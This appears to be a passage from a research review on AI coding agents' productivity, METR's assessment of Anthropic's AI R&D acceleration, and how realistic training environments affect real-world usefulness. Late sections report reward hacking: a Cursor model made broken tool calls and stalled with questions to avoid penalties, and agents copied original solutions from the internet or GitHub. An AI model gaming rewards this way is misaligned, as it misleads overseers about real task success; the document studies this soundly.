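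The groups also differed in ways other than earlier AI use. Projects with AI editors were much more popular, with a median of 423 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) compared with 68, and had received about six times as many pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that established projects may be slower to accept an agent's changes because they have more review and coordination to do. If so, an agent might have helped these projects little even without earlier AI use. The researchers also identified earlier AI use from configuration files, so the group counted as having none may include developers who used an AI editor but left no such files.

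The selection of projects may have inflated the gains. A project counted only if it had at least ten pull requests from agents, which excludes projects that tried an agent and soon stopped using it. The month of adoption includes an agent's pull request by definition, which may explain part of the first group's 111% jump in commits that month.

Complex code takes longer to understand, so the increase in complexity may slow someone else down months later, after a trial has ended. But the evidence that agents caused the increase is inconclusive. Two months before the projects with AI editors adopted agents, their code was already significantly more complex than the comparison projects' code, a difference that Agarwal and colleagues describe as concerning.

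An organization that already uses AI editors should therefore expect smaller gains from a new agent than one that starts without AI tools. Because the comparison group already has much of the benefit of AI, a small measured gain from a new agent does not mean that AI as a whole contributes little.

### What users say about their own productivity

Records show what people produced, but not what they would have produced without AI, so researchers ask them directly in surveys. METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. For speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would take without AI. Its questions about value included how long they would need to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

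The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for the questions about value. METR had expected the answers for speed to be higher, because people may count the full length of tasks they would not have done without AI, like the monitoring tool in the earlier example.

HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that in an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

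The median respondent to METR's survey put the value of AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first trial was under way in March 2025, and the developers in it believed that AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down. The survey's respondents were different people doing different work, so their estimate of 1.3 times could still be right, but the trial is a reason not to accept it without other evidence.

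The answers were fairly consistent, which is one reason to take them seriously. METR removed only 3% of responses for suspicious patterns. However, consistent answers can still be wrong, and two of the value questions that should have produced roughly equivalent answers did not. METR also read the seven responses that reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could find public results of the work for only two of them, and it was confident that both people had overstated the gain.

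METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the first trial, or they may have given too much weight to it. AI may also be less useful for their work.

The sample is another problem. METR found participants on GitHub and X, in academic directories and among its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Heavy AI users reported larger gains, so the median would be too high if they were also more likely to respond. METR suggests that companies ask managers and productivity researchers about their colleagues, since they might be less biased than people judging their own work.

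Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do. But most of the experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys are more recent, so better tools could explain part of the difference.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence from inside AI companies matters most for judging whether AI is speeding up its own development, and Anthropic has published some. According to The Decoder, the company's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March, the median estimate among 130 employees was that the model Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold.

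Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that even the code count implies a large effect. He assumed that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, and found that a researcher's effective output more than doubled in every economic model he tried. He notes that others at METR disagree. The assumption about conciseness is doubtful, because lines of code grew far more than commits in Demirer and colleagues' data.

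METR had also criticized Anthropic's surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, and METR objected to how Anthropic framed the survey and how much detail it asked for.

Anthropic gave METR much more information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, code counts, spending on agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. According to the main conclusions, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025,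 but would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The clearest public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR treats this growth as a measure of how productive the people and AI systems developing the models are, which is an unusual use of tests in which models mostly work alone.

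There is no control group, so any other change at Anthropic after October 2025 could also have contributed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and other causes account for 20% of the increase, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

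The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look too large. The estimate could also be too low if progress has sped up further in recent months.

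Staff reported much larger effects in informal polls on the company's Slack. Those using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast. For example, if staff did about 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the company would be only about twice as fast (1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2).

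### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have METR's conclusions without most of the grounds for them. They also cannot test the unreleased models, which affect the estimate. Adding newer internal models raised Anthropic's figure from 1.7 times to 1.9.

The redactions also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outside experts cannot check it for mistakes. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times as it learned more and is not confident in this conclusion. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team had some disagreements even with access to the data.

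Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies move faster. His reason is plausible, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what the public learns about its progress.

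An earlier case shows why access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

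### Between assisted and autonomous work

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working on its own, although METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. The line between assisted and autonomous work is blurry. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

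OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 35% of research tasks of that length in October. If that figure includes tasks on which someone intervened, and such tasks were still more than half of the successes, agents completed fewer than 18% without help. An intervention could be a one-line answer to an agent's question, with the agent doing nearly all the work, or an hour of repair, in which case the person may have saved little time.

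## What the results say about realism in training environments

None of the trials, evaluations and company records described so far compares two versions of an agent that differ only in their training. They can show that an agent does worse at real work than on a test, but not that its training environment is the reason. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 change the training, so they provide more direct evidence.

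### A version of the hypothesis that could fail

The realism-gap hypothesis is based on what companies and researchers reward in training. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, finds that existing methods typically reward only part of what good software needs, such as correct results when the code runs. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the developers of one leading open-source coding agent rewarded it only for verified task completion.

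If the hypothesis is right, agents trained on self-contained, automatically scored tasks should do worse on requirements that the scoring omits, such as documentation. Training on those requirements should narrow the gap.

To tell whether training makes passing code worse, we need to compare the share of it that reviewers accept before and after training, because the requirements that tests omit may just be harder to meet. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model's code passes the tests on 30% of tasks and reviewers would accept it on 15%. After training, the code passes on 60%. If reviewers now accept 30%, half of the passing code is acceptable, as before, even though the gap has grown from 15 to 30 percentage points. If they accept only 20%, the acceptable share has fallen to a third, as we would expect if training made passing code worse. In METR's study with maintainers, acceptance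 seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, but this could happen even if the quality of passing code never changed.

The first prediction fails if that share stays constant while training on automatic scores continues. The second fails if a copy of the model that is also rewarded for documentation writes documentation no better than a copy that is not. If only the second prediction holds, that would not show that the earlier training did harm, since a model can improve with practice at something it was always bad at.

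### Four inferences about training

Each row of this table is an argument from a result to a conclusion about training. The premise that connects the two is easy to leave unstated.

| Result | Missing premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| People took longer with AI | Only an unrealistic training environment would make them slower | Training environments are unrealistic |
| Agents score highly alone | The test includes the parts of real work that training leaves out | The realism gap is small |
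| People became faster with AI | They could not have become faster while the gap remained | The gap has closed |
| Agents' work fails professional review | The same model would have passed after more realistic training | Training caused the failure |

METR has made a cautious version of the argument from the slowdown. It hypothesizes that agents' advantage on automatically scored work "contributes to the apparent gap" between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon and the slowdown in METR's first developer trial, but it does not claim that this advantage is the only possible cause.

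The best case for this inference combines the slowdown with METR's 18-issue study. In that study, the same model passed the tests about as often as expected from its time horizon, but none of the reviewed code was mergeable. The agent therefore failed to meet requirements that the tests didn't cover, and a person needs time to meet them. But the developers in the trial spent only 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and an expert can lose time even with a flawless agent, so the slowdown adds little to the evidence from the code review.

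The same 18 issues provide the strongest case for a small gap. METR considers the 38% success rate "substantial evidence" that the core logic of these tasks was no harder to implement than that of its own one-hour test tasks. METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub, so copying does not explain the score. The score is a good reason to think that the ability to write working code carries over to real repositories, although the margin of error is wide. The tests don't check documentation, so the score is not evidence about that. A high score on cleaner tasks is weaker evidence that skills carry over, because the test may be unrealistic in the same ways as the training.

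People can also become faster while the share of test-passing code that is unacceptable stays the same. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI, and prompting, waiting and reviewing take 20. An older agent's code passes the tests 40% of the time and is acceptable 20% of the time, while a newer agent's code passes 80% of the time and is acceptable 40% of the time. Someone who discards unacceptable code and then does the task without AI needs 68 minutes on average with the older agent (20 + 0.8 × 60) and 56 with the newer one (20 + 0.6 × 60). Compared with working without AI, they are eight minutes slower with the older agent and four minutes faster with the newer one, although half of the code that passes the tests is unacceptable in both cases.

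A speedup would be evidence of a smaller gap only if researchers showed that the same people, doing the same tasks, spent less time repairing what the scoring omits. METR's second developer trial cannot show this, because the participants, projects and tools all changed and developers held back tasks. METR's pilot with two Claude models kept the task fixed, but the task was to make a script run faster, which a program can measure, so any gain could come entirely from abilities that automatic scoring already rewards.

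Failed reviews are the most direct evidence of the four. Most submissions that passed the tests still lacked adequate tests and documentation of their own, which fits METR's expectation that training on automatic scores favours work that a program can grade. METR also checked that the issues required no private information, and these projects hold their discussions in public, so missing context is a less likely explanation.

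However, the submissions that failed the tests had these problems at similar rates, and METR had done little elicitation. A model with no reinforcement learning might have made the same mistakes. METR leaves open whether the failures are fundamental or whether better elicitation or training would fix them.

### What the rival explanations predict

Several other things could explain why agents help less than their test scores suggest, and Becker discusses most of them in his talk. The table shows what each would predict on its own for an agent with a high test score. Within a column, the same letter marks the same prediction.

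| Explanation | Productivity trial | Automatically scored test | Human-judged test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism gap: training ignored some requirements | Less time saved than expected (A) | High score (B) | Reviewers reject much of the passing work (C) |
| Missing context: people know things the agent does not | Less time saved than expected (A) | High score if the instructions are complete (B) | Reviewers reject much of the passing work (C) |
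| Interaction overhead: prompting, waiting and review take long | Less time saved than expected (A) | High score (B) | Reviewers accept most of the passing work (D) |
| Weak elicitation: users and reviewers test a worse setup than the evaluators do | Less time saved than expected (A) | High score (B) | Reviewers reject much of the work (C) |
| Expert users: people are already fast without AI | Less time saved than expected (A) | High score (B) | Reviewers accept most of the passing work (D) |
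| Leaked test answers: the agent has seen the solutions | Less time saved than expected (A) | High score on leaked tasks, lower on new ones | Copied solutions may be accepted, but work on new tasks is worse |

We cannot use a productivity trial to distinguish between the six explanations. A result favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, and all six make a disappointing trial more likely.

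An automatically scored test can reveal leaked answers if it includes new tasks, but it cannot distinguish between the other five explanations. Human review can rule out two of them. If reviewers reject code that passed the tests, the reason cannot be interaction overhead or expert users, because no user took part. Missing context or weak elicitation could still be the reason instead of the realism gap. These two are the hardest to rule out because, like the realism gap, they make the agent's work worse.

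### Experiments that would separate them

A useful experiment would assign the same tasks to an agent, a person, and the two together, and have reviewers judge the finished work without knowing who did it. If the agent alone delivers acceptable work but people are no faster with it than without it, the cause is either how the person and agent work together or how fast the person already is. Including both maintainers and skilled newcomers would separate these explanations, because the agent's unaided work is the same for both groups and only the people differ.

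Scoring the same output under two rules shows how much the choice of rule matters, because the task, prompt and agent are identical. METR did this using maintainers' judgments. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* made a similar comparison for customer service and found that rule-based rewards were unrelated to the quality people perceived. Neither comparison shows why the agent produced its output.

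Giving agents a round of feedback and varying its content would help researchers tell whether an agent lacked skill, context, or an adequate prompt. A general reminder to check the documentation and follow the project's style adds no new information, so if that is enough, the agent already had the skill and the original prompt failed to elicit it. If the agent improves only after a reviewer explains that an odd line supports an older version of the software, it lacked context. If neither helps, it probably lacks the skill. Human contributors should get the same round of feedback so that researchers compare revised work from both groups.

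Researchers could also give the agent context before it starts, such as the project's written conventions and comments from past reviews. As a control, other runs would get general programming advice of the same length, since a longer prompt alone might make the agent more careful.

To show whether training is the cause, researchers would have to change the training. They would train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same computing budget, rewarding one copy for passing tests and the other for both passing tests and meeting the omitted requirement. Maintainers would then judge both copies' work on projects that neither copy had seen.

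It would be best to test both copies of the model, the one trained on tests alone and the one given extra training, with and without project notes. Suppose that without the notes, maintainers accept 30% of the code from the first copy and 48% from the second. If the notes raise these figures to 50% and 52%, they provide almost all the benefit of the extra training, so better instructions could replace it. If the notes leave both figures unchanged, the extra training taught the model something that context cannot supply.

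For such an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 40%, maintainers would have to review about 350 independent pull requests from each copy, more than METR's study with maintainers covered for all five of its models combined. This workload is one reason the studies that do change training mostly use AI judges or automatic tests to measure the result.

### Rewards from written criteria

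Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, come closest to the two-copy design. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash from the same starting point with and without a reward for code quality.

In the version without it, the model attempts each task 16 times. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If eight of the 16 pass, the average is 0.5 and every passing attempt has an advantage of 0.5, even if one solution is clean and another rewrites half the project.

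In the other version, a second AI model inspects the repository and compares the attempts. It ranks the passing ones by five criteria: whether the approach suits the problem, whether the code is precise, whether the changes are no larger than necessary, whether they avoid side effects, and whether they fit the project's conventions. Each passing attempt then gets a weight f between 0 and 1, and its advantage becomes

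A = (1 − R̄) × f / f̄,

where R̄ is the share of attempts that passed and f̄ is the average weight among them. If the clean solution has a weight of 1 and the messy one 0.5, their advantages are about 0.67 and 0.33. The total is still 1, so the ranking changes only how the credit is divided.

After 28 training steps, the copy trained with the quality reward solved 62.2% of tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, compared with 50.2% for the copy trained on tests alone. This difference exaggerates the benefit, because the tests-only copy had reached 58.5% at step 20 before its performance collapsed. A third run, which used the same quality weights without restoring the total credit, reached only 56.2%. The gain in test scores therefore depends on stable training as well as on what the reward includes.

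The quality of the code matters more for the hypothesis. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the training, rated work from both copies on 30 DeepSWE tasks without being told which copy had produced it. The average rating was 4.03 out of 5 for the copy trained with the quality reward and 3.70 for the copy trained without it. These averages appear to include attempts that failed the tests, so the ranking of passing attempts is a better measure. In that ranking, the copy trained with the quality reward had an average win rate of 69.8%.

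This supports the prediction that training a model on a previously omitted requirement improves how well it meets that requirement. But Claude judged the work by the same five criteria that the training had rewarded, and no maintainer reviewed it. The model may have learned to write code that AI graders score highly, which could differ from code that maintainers would merge. Dong and colleagues say they want to reduce the effort of review and revision, but they did not measure that effort.

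Written criteria can also reward how an agent works. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an AI grader repeatedly chose the best of several possible next steps, using criteria such as whether a step produced useful information and avoided careless errors. The model then trained on the resulting attempts that passed the tests. In the best configuration, it solved 42.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.6% for a model trained on passing attempts produced without the grader. It also made avoidable errors on 27.8% of tasks, compared with 32.7% for the other model.

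The grader had access to the correct human solution while choosing, so some of the improvement may come from steering the training examples toward the right files. The main outcome was still a test score, so the study shows that criteria beyond the tests can help a model pass tests, but not that its code would pass a review. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a related method in which an AI model writes separate criteria for each issue, including which files should change and how many steps the agent should need.

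### Simulated and real users in training

An environment can also be unrealistic because its simulated user behaves unlike a real one. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small chat assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had written to chatbots.

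Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, as judged by other language models. Real people showed no clear preference for the trained assistant, choosing it over the original 50.6% of the time (95% interval, 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the original 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%) and to the role-play-trained assistant 57.3% of the time (53.4% to 61.1%). The comparisons involved 283 people.

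This is the clearest evidence that realism in training affects how people experience the result. A 20-point gain in an unrealistic environment disappeared with real users, and changing only the simulator recovered part of it. However, the assistant tested was very different from a coding agent. It had three billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and people used it for writing tasks such as blog posts. On a separate benchmark built from real conversations, the choice of simulator made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that such tasks depend more on solving the problem than on responding to the user.

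Simulated users can sometimes be useful in training. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes UserRL, a system that trained a model with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning. The survey reports that tests with real people confirmed that the model had improved.

The company that makes the Cursor code editor has tried replacing simulated users with its customers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. They release a version of the coding model Composer, turn users' responses into rewards, and can produce an updated version in about five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates their account to March 2026.

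In a randomized comparison of versions, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor published no confidence intervals for these figures. An edit may also stay in the code because nobody checked it, so rewarding edits that last could favour mistakes that are hard to notice.

Real users did not prevent the model from exploiting the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so the model began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It also put off risky edits by asking questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

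Cursor had used a similar method earlier for the model that suggests code as people type. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people typed about as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had a fifth fewer to read. The training would then have made the model less work to use without making it contribute more code, and a test of the model alone could easily miss that improvement. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* similarly claims, about a later model, that benchmarks do not adequately capture communication style or whether a model applies the right amount of effort, though both matter in practice.

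Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to write routine code and leave decisions to the programmer. Using programs written by people, they trained it to continue the code only as far as another language model could predict it, so it learned to stop where the programmer would have to make a choice.

In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the coding assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted, which suggests they had less to repair. But the assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, so people may have written more of the code themselves. These figures do not measure whether they finished sooner.

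### Feedback and tasks from real projects

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used data from 125,528 work sessions in which senior engineers at the company conversed with a coding assistant. An AI model labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral. The team then trained two versions of a model on the conversations. One ignored the labels, while the other learned to avoid the kinds of response the engineers had rejected.

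Using the feedback raised the score on a private company benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, whose open-source issues are less like the engineers' own work, the score rose from 54.2% to 59.8%. The SWE-bench gain, though smaller, is better evidence that the improvement extends beyond the setting where the feedback was collected.

The engineers' complaints complicate the hypothesis. About 57% of the negative replies concerned errors in carrying out the task and 21% concerned misunderstandings, though these shares are approximate because an AI model assigned the labels. A good test could catch many of the execution errors, so much of the dissatisfaction may reflect ordinary unreliability rather than requirements that cannot be scored automatically.

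Building environments from real repositories makes the code realistic, but it does not guarantee a realistic reward. The Qwen Team's method uses software to separate the fix in a merged pull request from its tests, restore the project to its earlier state, and check that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. The resulting task can still leave out what the maintainers wanted, because they may have settled it in an offline discussion or relied on an unwritten convention. Some task descriptions referred to private Slack conversations, and some tests required the agent to reproduce a typing error. *CodeMidas* (2026), which describes a way to build environments from existing code, cites research on tests that accept incorrect fixes and tests that are too restrictive.

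The Qwen Team built an AI judge to find tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Removing these tasks from training improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so an agent's failures in training can make real work look harder than it is.

Agents also found shortcuts, such as retrieving the original solution from the internet. After the researchers added the task filter and monitored how agents reached their answers, success through cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench, while success without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of all attempts, the apparent success rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a more realistic environment can produce a better agent with a lower score.

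Some requirements appear only after the task has ended. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) finds that code written by agents can affect later maintenance. Even if it uses a real repository, an environment that stops when the tests pass cannot reward code for being easy to change later. To do that, it would have to include a later task that builds on the agent's earlier work.

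### The missing measurement of uplift

None of these training studies measures uplift for people, such as how much sooner they finish work of the same quality when a model's training is more realistic. Suh and colleagues measured which assistant people preferred, and Cursor measured how people responded to edits and suggestions. Ellis and colleagues came closest by measuring how much accepted code people deleted.

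METR's pilot with two models suggests how researchers could test the effect of more realistic training. They could randomly assign people to one of two copies of an agent that differ only in how realistic their training was, give everyone the same task in an existing project, and have maintainers judge the finished code. They would need to record the time people spend repairing the agent's work separately from the time they spend prompting, waiting and reviewing. If the copy with more realistic training reduced repair time by ten minutes but people still spent just as long checking its work, the training would have narrowed the realism gap but left most of the interaction overhead.
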